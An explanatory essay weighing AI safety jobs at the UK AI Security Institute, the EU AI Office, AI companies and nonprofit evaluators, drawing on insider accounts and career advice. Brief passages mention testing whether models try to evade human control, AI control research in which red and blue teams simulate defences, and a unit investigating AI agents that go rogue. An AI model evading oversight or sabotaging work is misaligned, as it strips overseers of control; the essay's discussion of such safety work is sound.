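# How much impact UK and EU government jobs offer people working on AI safety

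## The jobs, the alternatives and what counts as impact

People who want to reduce the risks from advanced AI can work for a government, a company that builds the technology, or a nonprofit that studies and tests it. A machine-learning engineer, for example, might have four job offers. The first is from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models and researching their risks. The second is from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The third is from an AI company's safety team, and the fourth is from a nonprofit evaluator that would have her test that company's models from outside.

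In all four jobs she would work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. She might run much the same test in each. The jobs differ in who reads her results and what they can do with them, what she learns, and who would have taken the job if she had turned it down.

### Posts in the British government

AISI was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. It also researches remedies, and has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers who do the same. AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has policy, operations and strategy teams, but doesn't give their size. This is a lot of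 money for a government to spend on the subject. The American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

The British figure is about to rise. The government promised AISI an additional £120 million in its October 2026 budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP didn't say what period the money covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual £66 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* gives the same figure and also reports £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That unit may eventually need the same kind of people.

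AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet. Until July 2026 it sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham abolished when he became Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the functions that move to the centre, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. (The footer of AISI's website still named the old department at the end of November.)

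Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) design and run tests. They measure how much help a model gives to someone planning a cyberattack, whether its safeguards hold up against misuse, and whether it tries to evade human control. Engineers build the systems the tests run on. AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, an advert from July 2026, describes a week of writing production code, working out how an attacker might get into a new testing pipeline, and building tools to detect intrusions. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. Much of the work at a research institute is not research, and another example is AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, advertised in August 2026. Vacancies are fairly few at any one time. *UK Government, AI Security Institute*, a page on the job board of the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, showed six in June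 2026.

A policy official spends the week differently, briefing a minister, agreeing a position with another department, drafting a consultation and talking to a company. Officials who work on AI strategy are now in the Cabinet Office, while AI regulation has moved to the enlarged business department, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* explains. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, works across both departments. In the same reorganisation, Burnham created the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses a new AI Taskforce that is to drive the government's overall AI strategy. Burnham also wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, so officials have the large task of turning his principles (human control, openness, independent oversight, keeping the technology from bad actors) into a text that other governments will accept.

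### Posts in the EU institutions

The AI Office exists to carry out the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act puts extra safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls "models with systemic risk". A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to investigate and fine developers, powers that AISI lacks.

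The EU AI Office has about 145 staff, according to a Commission official in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* (August 2026). The Commission had planned for 140, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). Most of the staff do not work on frontier models. Some promote robotics research or useful applications of AI, and others help national governments apply the AI Act consistently. Unit A3, one of six, oversees the most capable models. It has 37 officials according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, and 36 according to The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

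AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said that the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people", but that number is so close to the size of the existing unit that AP may have been counting the unit itself. If AP did mean new recruits, they had not shown up by late September, when the New York Times put the unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Reports on the office's resources give staff numbers but no budget to compare with AISI's £66 million.

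A vacancy in the safety unit, open until September 2026, covered technical, legal, operational and paralegal work, according to the summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The unit's first month with its new powers gives a better idea of the work. On 29 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some about the security and outside evaluation of their models and others about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request has to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, and warn of fines. Lawyers have to get those details right, while technical specialists have to know what to ask for and judge the answers. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

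Many of these specialists are contract agents rather than permanent officials, who can move between subjects and departments over a whole career. The institutions usually recruit permanent officials by competition, and graduates enter at a grade called AD5.

Some Commission officials draft law instead of enforcing it. They gather evidence, write and rewrite articles, clear the text with other departments, and explain it to the European Parliament and national governments, who will amend it. Small changes in wording have large effects, even though the work can look remote from AI safety. The "AI Omnibus" of 2026, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. An official who works on such a law affects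 every company it covers, but is only one of many people who shape the text.

### The alternatives

The frontier companies employ people to make models safer, test them before release, write the rules on what users may do with them, and deal with governments. The job board that carried the AI Office vacancy also listed three jobs in the United States: a safeguards enforcement analyst at Anthropic, and a lead on frontier AI risks and a manager for model policy at OpenAI. People in such jobs work close to the decisions about a model, and they answer to the company that wants to sell it.

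Independent evaluators test models without building them. METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of tasks an AI system can complete on its own. Evaluators can publish findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet, but they often depend on the company for access to its models. Some also work for regulators, such as the AI Office.

Think tanks write the research and proposals that officials draw on, and campaign groups press officials to act, though the two overlap. In July 2026 SaferAI, a nonprofit, joined other organisations in an open letter that urged the Commission to use its new AI Act enforcement powers. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). SaferAI can say this in public,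 which a Commission official mostly cannot, but it has no power to open an investigation.

### How to judge impact

Much of the vocabulary for comparing these jobs comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Most comparisons rely on six terms.

- Importance is the amount of harm at stake. A model that helped someone to make a biological weapon could do far more damage than an unlabelled deepfake, and the AI Office has rules to enforce on both.
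- Tractability is how much progress extra work would bring. An evaluator who cannot get access to a model will learn little about it, however skilled she is, and The Next Web reports that the AI Office has had this trouble with some frontier models.
- Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into a problem. One recruit adds almost 3% to a unit of 37 people and less than 1% to a unit of 150.
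- Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. If she finds ten flaws in a model and the runner-up would have found eight, she has added two.
- Career capital means the skills, knowledge, contacts and credentials that make a person more useful in later jobs. An engineer who has passed AISI's security vetting and seen how ministers take decisions has two things that most engineers lack.
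- Personal fit is how well a particular person is likely to do a particular job. Someone who enjoys breaking into computer systems and dreads legal drafting probably belongs on AISI's security team and not among the authors of formal information requests.

Importance, tractability and neglectedness describe a problem, and people often combine them by multiplication:

good done per extra worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra worker)

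The product makes sense because the middle units cancel. Since the terms are multiplied, a high value for one cannot make up for a value near zero for another. The safety unit in Brussels looks very neglected, with 37 officials to cover all the world's leading developers, and according to Dagens PS the job will probably take more than 150. But if the obstacle were access to models rather than a shortage of staff, a thirty-eighth official would achieve less than these numbers would lead one to expect.

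Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to observe. Wallich, who now works at the nonprofit Constellation Institute, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the number of safety staff in public institutions is not keeping pace with private AI development. Wallich also developed a course on frontier AI with a colleague at AISI. It has reached over 400 civil servants, a kind of contribution that none of the job titles above would suggest.

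The other three terms depend on the people involved, which makes the sum harder to work out. The runner-up in the flaw-finding example takes another job, perhaps a useful one, and the sum has to include what he does there. The engineer with four offers has to subtract what she would have done in the best of the three she declines.

Estimates of the impact of "a job at AISI" or "a job at the AI Office" also hide wide differences between posts. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's Chief Technology Officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Few posts in the field have had that much reach, and the security engineer's post does not. In Brussels, one official may be questioning a leading developer about how it secures its models while a colleague chases one of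 more than 30 companies that have not published a summary of their training data. A case for government work based on the best posts is therefore of little use to an applicant without a fair chance of getting one, while a case against it based on the average post underestimates the impact open to an applicant who has that chance.

Influence now also differs from influence later. AISI had clear immediate influence in November 2026, when its directors wrote to the Prime Minister in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read to a parliamentary committee their conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute was highly uncertain of this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the letter also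 warned of significant limitations in current safety techniques. No one knows how much of the credit belongs to any one tester at AISI.

A government job can also lead to influence years later. Matthieu Delescluse, whom the Commission put in charge of the safety unit in January 2026, had spent much of his career on telecoms policy and mobile roaming prices. Narayan was a civil servant before he became an MP in 2024 and minister for AI two years later, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Both reached senior posts, but plenty of officials with similar beginnings never had a say in AI decisions. Someone who expects the decisive choices about AI within three years also has less reason to value a post that would give them influence only in ten.

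### Where the disagreement lies

People who recommend government posts to engineers and people who recommend other jobs disagree about how far EU law reaches, whether British testing changes what companies release and what governments do, and whether political support will last. The AI Act applies to models on the European market, but some people expect it to have more influence through the "Brussels effect", in which firms adopt EU rules worldwide or other governments copy them. The effect of British testing is disputed because AISI cannot order anyone to do anything. Political support may not last in either place. Britain has just abolished AISI's parent department, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warns that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. The EU has delayed parts of its own law.

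The remaining two questions concern the engineer more directly. One is whether pay and promotion are good enough to keep able people in these posts, and how useful the experience is to them afterwards. The other is how much difference she would make in London or Brussels, compared with whoever would otherwise have the job and with what she could do at the company or the nonprofit.

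## The case for joining the British or EU institutions

The best arguments for these posts come from people who have held them. Geoffrey Irving was a research director at AISI and then its chief scientist, and Joseph Bloom leads one of its research teams. A few current and former staff of the European Commission have made the case for working there. All of them were encouraging readers to apply, so they had a reason to make the work sound good. But they have also seen officials use or ignore technical research, which most outsiders have not.

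### Irving's case for AISI

Irving had worked on AI for ten years, and led research teams at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, before he took his first government job, at AISI, in April 2024. When AISI announced his appointment, it recalled that one potential recruit had told the people setting up the institute that they might get some good staff but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

Irving's *Why I joined AISI* (2024) gives two reasons for the move. The first is that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI. He expected good technical solutions given enough time, but every existing approach still had theoretical or experimental hurdles to clear before anyone could rely on it. The world therefore needed time, and companies were badly placed to provide it. He thought most of their staff and leaders mean well, but the market constantly pushes them to put speed ahead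 of caution. Governments can make the risks public and help rival companies coordinate.

Irving's second reason was that all kinds of safety work were short of people, and technical work close to policy was even shorter, especially of senior researchers. He asked many people about the choice, and all but one thought he would do more good at AISI than on a company's safety team. He wanted more safety researchers to follow him, though not all of them.

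An argument from scarcity gets weaker as people respond to it. AISI grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026), which announced that one of AISI's strategists was leaving to run the nonprofit. But in a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Irving told Tom Reed, who used to test models at AISI, that the institute still found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers. Irving's 2024 argument therefore still applies to someone who could direct a research programme, but rather less to a promising graduate.

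Irving also wrote that AISI had "enormous levers" for creating safe and beneficial alternatives to risky actions. His main evidence was the institute's part in the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. He told Reed that such levers might matter because the training methods that make a very advanced system safe could be slower and more expensive than other methods, perhaps by a factor of two to ten. A company in a close race would struggle to choose the safer methods, but even a little government pressure on all the companies at once might change its decision.

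Irving also had a personal reason. Safety work inside a company can make AI safer and also speed up its development. He thought the benefits often outweighed the harm, but the trade-off made him uneasy and he was relieved to no longer face it.

### What he reported two years later

Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) calls the institute his favourite job to date and gives an example of quick influence. Within days of his arrival, colleagues asked him to check the technical accuracy of the Seoul Commitments, the voluntary safety promises that AI companies made at the 2024 summit. A researcher at one company would rarely get to work on a text that also covered its competitors. But Irving doesn't say what he changed, and he arrived with a reputation that few recruits have, so a new engineer is unlikely to get such a request in her first week.

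He also says that AISI's results on Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, drew wide attention in the British and other governments. Much of the remaining evidence is confidential, as is common with government work. Irving says he has seen "many examples" of technical research informing important policy choices, and that more happens behind the scenes. His account is some evidence of influence, but applicants can't use it to estimate how likely a typical piece of research is to change a decision.

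In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving named three things AISI gave him that OpenAI and DeepMind had not: closeness to national security officials, closeness to policy, and other governments' willingness to listen. The last is the hardest for a nonprofit to copy. AISI's staff would take their own findings to a foreign government together with findings from METR or Apollo, both independent evaluators. Irving said officials listened to the combined findings far more readily than they would have to the nonprofits alone, because "sometimes governments only listen to governments".

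Irving also said that many safety researchers at AI companies are making a mistake by staying. Each tends to think she is the only person pursuing her research agenda. He thinks the company would pick up some of that work if she left, while her general knowledge would be much scarcer in a government. His argument is about diminishing returns, and he accepts that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once. A later section discusses counterfactual impact, including how much a company loses when one researcher leaves.

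People who hesitate to work in government often worry about bureaucracy. Irving found AISI less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, mainly because AISI was small, though it became somewhat more bureaucratic as it grew.

### What his departure shows

Irving no longer thinks he was setting safety research aside when he left DeepMind to advise on policy. He had believed this because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power, but in *Reflections on AISI* he calls that belief "a bad take". Some research does need that access, such as training at full scale or looking inside the newest models. But he thinks people in companies easily come to see this research as all that matters. Habit and groupthink then keep them within a narrow range of approaches, and outsiders can try the others.

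One example is AISI's research on "control", which means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. No developer had such defences when the work began, so AISI's researchers had to simulate them, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind, though Irving doesn't claim that AISI caused this.

The admission makes AISI look better than Irving had expected, but it makes AISI's competitors look better too. He says the institute's work is sometimes good because it happens inside government, and sometimes because AISI is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A well-funded nonprofit could offer the second advantage.

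Irving has now left to start such a nonprofit. He gives family reasons in both the essay and the interview: living in the United States is better for his partner, and he can do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to keep advising AISI, and he urged experienced researchers to apply for his old job. None of this suggests that he had lost faith in the institute, although someone staying on as an adviser is unlikely to publish complaints about it. The move also doesn't show that he ranks nonprofits above AISI, since he decided to live in California first.

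His choice of employer in California is more informative, because the leading AI companies are there too. The new organisation, Resolution, works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its founders say they stayed out of the companies because they "might need to yell" if the problem proves too hard, and because they think safety research in the companies has converged on too few approaches. Only the first reason may also count against joining AISI, since civil servants are seldom free to raise a public alarm whenever they like.

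Irving's family circumstances can't explain why colleagues went with him. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, of AISI's Alignment Team, are among Resolution's founders, and more researchers from that team have joined. The organisation hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, much of it to automate research. Whatever their individual reasons, several people who knew AISI well chose to pursue ambitious alignment theory elsewhere. That should matter to an applicant who wants to do the same research, but much less to one who wants to test models or advise ministers, which Resolution was not founded to do.

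### Bloom's case: two possible futures

Bloom, who leads AISI's Model Transparency team, made his argument on the forum LessWrong around the start of May 2026. He was hiring at the time and said he spoke only for himself. He asks what an AISI researcher would achieve in two possible futures.

In one future, politicians are willing to act firmly on AI. Bloom thinks this may be the less likely future, but Britain could be quite influential in it. A government that wants to regulate needs people who know which rules would work. His team studies how to monitor and audit AI systems, and builds the expertise and contacts that officials would then need. In the other future, politicians do little and the companies decide for themselves. AISI can still help by "making the good path easier" for them. Its researchers attack a company's safeguards, show where they fail and point out weak steps in the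 argument that a model is safe. This gives the company a more precise idea of what to fix and puts it under a little more pressure to fix it.

Bloom gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows how the reasoning works. Suppose there is a 20% chance of strong political will, and that a researcher does ten units of good in that future and one unit in the other. Her expected impact is then:

(0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 1) = 2.8 units

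Two of the 2.8 units come from the less likely future. Someone who put its probability at 2% would calculate a total of about 1.2, and might have more impact elsewhere. So an applicant's view of politics can matter more to her decision than her view of AISI. The first future has perhaps become easier to imagine since May, now that a Prime Minister has read AISI's warning aloud to a parliamentary committee.

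For the second future, Bloom relies on AISI's relationships with companies, government and technical experts. His team later got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tested it before its release. The section on British testing discusses whether such tests change what companies do. Bloom also likes METR's review of a company's report on sabotage risks and thinks AISI's work can play a similar role. But METR is a nonprofit, so this part of his case supports independent testing in general, while the part about advising a government that has decided to act supports AISI in particular.

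Bloom also argues that AISI's staff have good incentives. They can't have significant conflicts of interest, and most of the senior ones could already be working at a frontier company, so they have little need to impress one. He concedes that some junior colleagues may hope for a company job later. An evaluator who does has a reason to go easy on a future employer, and AISI's managers presumably have to watch for such leniency.

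### The Commission insiders' case

In *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a February 2026 post, current and former Commission staff make the case to effective altruists ("EAs") for working in Brussels. They start with the law and organise their argument by importance, tractability and neglectedness.

The post argues that EU work is important because the EU makes binding law for 450 million people. It calls the AI Act the only comprehensive AI law in any major jurisdiction, and says that any company offering frontier models in the EU has to follow the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The last claim is slightly overstated, since companies may meet the Act's duties without following the Code. The post also covers animal welfare, global health and biosecurity. Someone worried about AI-assisted biological weapons might have as much to do on the law that the Commission proposed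 in December 2025, which would make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, as on the AI Act.

The insiders argue that the work is tractable because even fairly junior officials can make highly influential decisions, especially on matters that are not openly political. One example is deciding which evaluations a frontier AI company must run. Some officials have almost sole control over whole chapters of a draft law, or over tens of millions of euros a year.

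This discretion has limits, because officials can lose even a well-drafted proposal when a powerful industry objects. In 2023 the Commission was close to finishing what would have been the world's most comprehensive reform of farm animal welfare, but it dropped the plan after large protests by farmers. AI companies lobby too, so officials probably have the most freedom on questions that look too technical to fight over.

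The post concedes that "most jobs in the Commission are fairly low impact". Influence depends much less on rank than on working in the right unit (the small division that handles a particular subject). The best units are often no harder to enter than the rest, because most applicants are looking for something else. But outsiders find it hard to tell which units matter, and an official's first unit tends to shape her later moves even though the rules let her change fields. The insiders therefore advise people to talk to Commission staff before choosing.

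How serious this problem is depends on how a person gets in. The post recommended the 2026 competition for permanent officials at the graduate grade, AD5. Commenters estimated that a candidate had a roughly 5% chance of reaching the reserve list and then about a one in three chance of being recruited from it. The overall chance of recruitment is therefore less than 2%, and a successful candidate would still need to find the right unit.

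A specialist can aim for the right unit from the start. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the call that closed in September, describes plans for about 40 contract posts over 2027 if the budget allows. Most would be in the safety unit or the unit for regulation and compliance. Technology specialists would build and run model evaluations and join the teams that investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. For an engineer who cares about frontier AI, the low impact of most Commission jobs is therefore mainly a reason to avoid jobs outside these units.

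The neglectedness argument rests on a guess that roughly two dozen of the Commission's 32,000 staff are effective altruists or close to the movement, which is fewer than one in a thousand. The insiders add that a new recruit's impact is often "entirely counterfactual", because the person she displaces would have had very different values. The guess is open to doubt as a basis for that claim, because officials can do useful safety work without sharing the movement's outlook. One commenter with long experience of the institutions replied that idealists had been common for decades in the departments for health and the environment. The insiders agreed, but said that few colleagues choose their subject by asking where they could prevent the most harm. They think one policy topic can easily matter a hundred times more than another within the same field.

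AI may also be the least neglected of the four subjects. The post says that most of them have only one or two like-minded officials each. Three subjects with two officials each would account for six of the two dozen, and many of the others may well work on AI. In spring 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, 2026). Anyone who joins that unit will therefore probably displace a competent specialist, if she displaces anyone. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has had trouble finding people, so she may instead fill a post that would have stayed empty. In that case, all of her work would be additional, whatever her values.

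### Expertise and access, or legal power

The British and EU cases differ more than they seem to. Irving and Bloom value AISI for its expertise and for the people willing to talk to it. The Commission staff value the power to write and enforce rules that companies must obey, and say little about the quality of research in Brussels.

Suppose the engineer with four job offers suspects that a new model's safeguards are weak. At AISI, she would test the model if its developer had agreed to share it, then explain the problem to the company and perhaps to a minister. She might get the model before its release, since AISI promises staff such access to several frontier models on its *Careers* page. But she couldn't make the company change anything. At the AI Office, she might have less help from experts and would have to follow a formal procedure. But if the company refused to cooperate, her office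 could fine it, restrict the model or order the model's withdrawal from the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The responses to Mythos in the spring of 2026 illustrate the contrast. Other governments wanted to read AISI's results on the model. When the member of parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models, Virkkunen could point to the unit's staff and the enforcement powers due in August.

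AISI would lose much of its value if companies stopped sharing models or ministers stopped listening to it, as would the AI Office if the Commission were reluctant to use its powers. An engineer should therefore lean towards AISI if they trust voluntary cooperation more than enforcement, and towards the AI Office if they trust enforcement more.

Many people don't have both options. The AI Office's call was limited to EU citizens. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, though its other posts have stricter rules. Timing also matters, since in late November 2026 AISI's website listed no open technical roles and the AI Office's call had been closed for more than two months.

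## What career advisers say, and the case for going elsewhere first

Career advisers have less of a stake in the answer than Irving, Bloom and the Commission staff, and they compare government with the alternatives. Most of the published advice comes from 80,000 Hours, and most of it is about the United States. There is much less advice on Europe. In *Career Resources* (2022), AI Safety Fundamentals collected links for people interested in European policy but admitted that it did not yet have expertise on the subject.

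### What 80,000 Hours recommends

In its 2023 review of careers in AI governance, 80,000 Hours expected the US federal government to be "the most significant player in AI governance for the foreseeable future". It said more cautiously that the UK, the EU and China "may all present opportunities for impactful AI governance work". Its newer guide to federal jobs, *AI policy in the US government*, published before the November 2026 midterm elections, still ranks the US first, calling the federal government "likely to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world". *Technical governance*, 80,000 Hours' 2026 review of jobs that combine engineering with policy, also takes its main examples of government employers from the United States.

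In its guide to federal jobs, 80,000 Hours generally doesn't recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant career capital from outside government.

Part of the reasoning applies only to Washington. The White House chooses the political appointees who set strategy, and career officials mostly carry it out, so junior civil servants work under a layer of appointees. 80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs* explains that British civil servants advise ministers directly and keep their jobs when the government changes. But promotion is slow in Britain too. The same profile, which uses figures from several years ago, says it takes about 15 years to get from a graduate scheme to the senior civil service.

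The warning therefore carries over fairly well to a graduate who joins the British civil service or the Commission as a generalist and hopes to move into AI work later. It hardly applies to an engineer who joins AISI or the AI Office's safety unit, because she would work on frontier models from the start and probably has the outside experience that the exception covers.

Other advice from 80,000 Hours is harder to apply. In 2023 it said that people early in their careers should generally build career capital rather than aim for one particular high-impact job. A later guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, adds that they should avoid specialising narrowly in AI if doing so would keep them from gaining networks, credentials and broader policy skills. Taken literally, this advice would steer some graduates away from a testing job at AISI and towards a general post at the Treasury. That makes sense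 only if the important decisions about AI are still many years away.

### Three conditions for a British post

80,000 Hours gives its clearest test for a British government job in its older civil service profile, which draws on conversations with eight civil servants and a few other people who knew the system. By that test, the civil service can be among the highest-impact options for someone who has a good chance of getting an influential role, can work on policy relevant to one of the world's most pressing problems, and has a clear "edge" over the typical official, such as specialist knowledge.

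The second and third conditions favour different jobs for an engineer. At AISI all the work is on a pressing problem, but many of her colleagues would also be excellent engineers, so her advantage would be small. In an ordinary policy team she might be the only person who could read a machine-learning paper, but the team might spend most of its time on something else. 80,000 Hours says that even a computer science degree is often highly valued in policy work, which suggests that ordinary policy teams deserve more attention from engineers than they tend to get.

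The old profile also estimates the value of an official's influence. It divides a government budget of about £800 billion among the civil servants at graduate level or above, which gives about £6 million each. It guesses that a talented official could improve how well budgets are spent by 1–10%, which would be worth £60,000 to £600,000 a year. But this method doesn't suit AISI. The institute's £66 million comes to roughly £660,000 for each of its 100 or so technical staff, so the same guess would value a tester's work at £6,600 to £66,000 a year, less than many testers are paid. Any case for employing testers depends on what companies and ministers do with their results, which a calculation based on budgets leaves out.

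80,000 Hours concluded in its profile that a civil service job that meets the three conditions is probably better than "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. But it didn't compare the civil service job with one at METR or on Anthropic's safety team.

Job boards don't settle the comparison either. The opportunities board run by Effective Altruism labels the vacancy in the AI Office's safety unit as having "direct high impact on an important cause". It gives the same label to an AISI post in *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* and to a research fellowship at GovAI, a nonprofit, so the label doesn't help an applicant choose among the three. 80,000 Hours lists the AI Office on the same page as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and for Anthropic it includes only jobs in safety, policy and security. A listing shows that someone thought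 the job worth considering, but not how it compares with the others on the page.

### Washington first

The case for Washington starts with the US federal government's jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the supply chain for the chips they use to train their models. Washington could regulate how American companies develop their models, whereas AISI needs companies' permission to test models and the AI Office's authority depends on companies operating in the European market.

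Export controls show how governments use this power and how easily it can go wrong. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of AI chips above a certain level of performance. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the limit. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close another gap, which had let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud. 80,000 Hours uses this example to show that policies fail without people who understand the technology. It also shows that the US government has much more control over the hardware than the UK or EU, although Europe has some because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

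An anonymous European made a fuller comparison in *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* (2020), written while planning their own career. They thought careers in US national security policy had more impact than careers in European foreign policy or British technology policy and, less confidently, than careers in EU regulation. Their reasons were that the United States has more global influence and more advanced AI, and that its government and think tanks have more relevant jobs. They conceded that European work was more neglected, and thought it might become the better choice if hundreds of effective altruists went into American policy while very few worked in Europe.

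One of the author's reasons has held up poorly. The author predicted that the EU's opportunity to shape AI law would soon close and that the next major law might be 10 to 20 years away, because about 20 years passed between the EU's two main data protection laws. But the EU was already amending the AI Act two years after it came into force. The reasons based on American power and American companies have held up much better.

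But most Europeans cannot take these jobs because, according to 80,000 Hours, most federal jobs require US citizenship. The 2020 post says that an immigrant first needs an employer willing to sponsor a visa or green card, which involves legal fees and paperwork, and can then expect to become a citizen 6 to 10 years after arriving. A European who moved at the end of 2026 could therefore first apply for most federal jobs between 2032 and 2036, or sooner if they married an American. Many of the most relevant jobs also require a security clearance, and the post lists work for another government among the things that might cause trouble. A few years at AISI could therefore complicate an application for clearance, though the author thought British citizens were the best placed of all Europeans because of Britain's intelligence alliance with the US.

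People can influence Washington without a federal job. Many think tanks accept foreigners, and some congressional offices can hire people with green cards. Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* advertised jobs at the research organisation RAND, in both the United States and Europe, that were open to non-Americans. But someone who takes this route gives up much of the original advantage, because she would advise the people with jurisdiction instead of exercising it herself.

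Many of the best US government posts are partisan, and even a past donation can limit someone to posts under one party. An appointee can expect to lose her job when the other party takes the White House. Still, an American who wants to work in government should probably start in Washington unless she has a strong personal reason to live in Europe. A European who hopes to work in Washington eventually has a harder choice, since policy expertise and contacts don't transfer well. The anonymous author points out that a strong network in Berlin helps far more with finding the next job there than with finding one in Washington.

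### Does EU work matter for advanced AI?

The preference for Washington led to a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether EU work was worth doing. Michael Aird's *Collection of work on ‘Should you focus on the EU’* (2022) lists 14 contributions from 2019 to 2023, nine of them from 2022. Aird also wrote one of the clearest summaries of the case for the EU, although he didn't want more people to act on it.

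In *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, Aird (2022) separates the EU's influence abroad from its influence at home. He gives four ways EU rules might spread. The first is the Brussels effect on companies. Second, other governments might copy the rules because they are busy, lack expertise, or want someone to blame if the rules fail. Third, EU diplomacy might make strict rules seem normal. Fourth, Europe might be a testing ground where other lawmakers learn what works and which rules anger which companies. Aird thought newcomers paid too much attention to the Brussels effect and that all four deserved significant weight.

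Influence at home would matter if a European company led the field or came close behind, or if there were several important developers, perhaps three to ten, and at least one was European. Aird thought the scenario with several developers had received too little analysis, but he agreed with most people in the debate that the EU's influence abroad was the better reason to care.

He nevertheless thought that the EU was "probably already getting enough attention" from people in AI governance, though he said he had written quickly and outside his area of expertise. One reviewer of his draft countered that without a common EU position on AI, governments with good policies might lack a powerful ally.

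Sceptics in the wider debate objected that EU legislation might come too late if very advanced AI arrived within about five years, because a law takes years to pass and more years to change how companies work. They also doubted that EU law could do much about a military project in the United States or China. Supporters answered that the first legal definitions of terms such as "robustness" could shape the industry for decades, making early work unusually valuable.

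The debate took place before the AI Office existed, and most of it before ChatGPT was released. It was mainly about whether to spend time on a law that was still a draft. Someone who joined the safety unit in 2027 would be enforcing rules that already apply, so the objection about timing is much weaker for the jobs now on offer in Brussels, though it still applies to officials who draft new laws. Aird's judgement that the EU had enough attention is also out of date as advice about these jobs, since nobody could have applied for them in 2022. The doubt about military projects is as strong as it was then.

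### Companies first

A company's safety staff can study a model while it is still in training. AISI may not see it until shortly before release, when changing it is expensive. This is the main reason to work for a company first, and 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) adds several others. Staff may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than outsiders do. People who design a company's safety procedures can talk to those who will have to follow them. One company's policy can also spread to its rivals, as seems to have happened after Anthropic published its "responsible scaling policy".

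According to 80,000 Hours, decisions inside a company also help determine what it shares with regulators and how much anyone knows about a model's risks. The AI Office can demand documents, but company staff have already decided which tests to run and what to write down. The difference between government and company work may be greatest for a security engineer. At AISI she would protect the systems that run the tests, while at a company she could protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would most want to steal.

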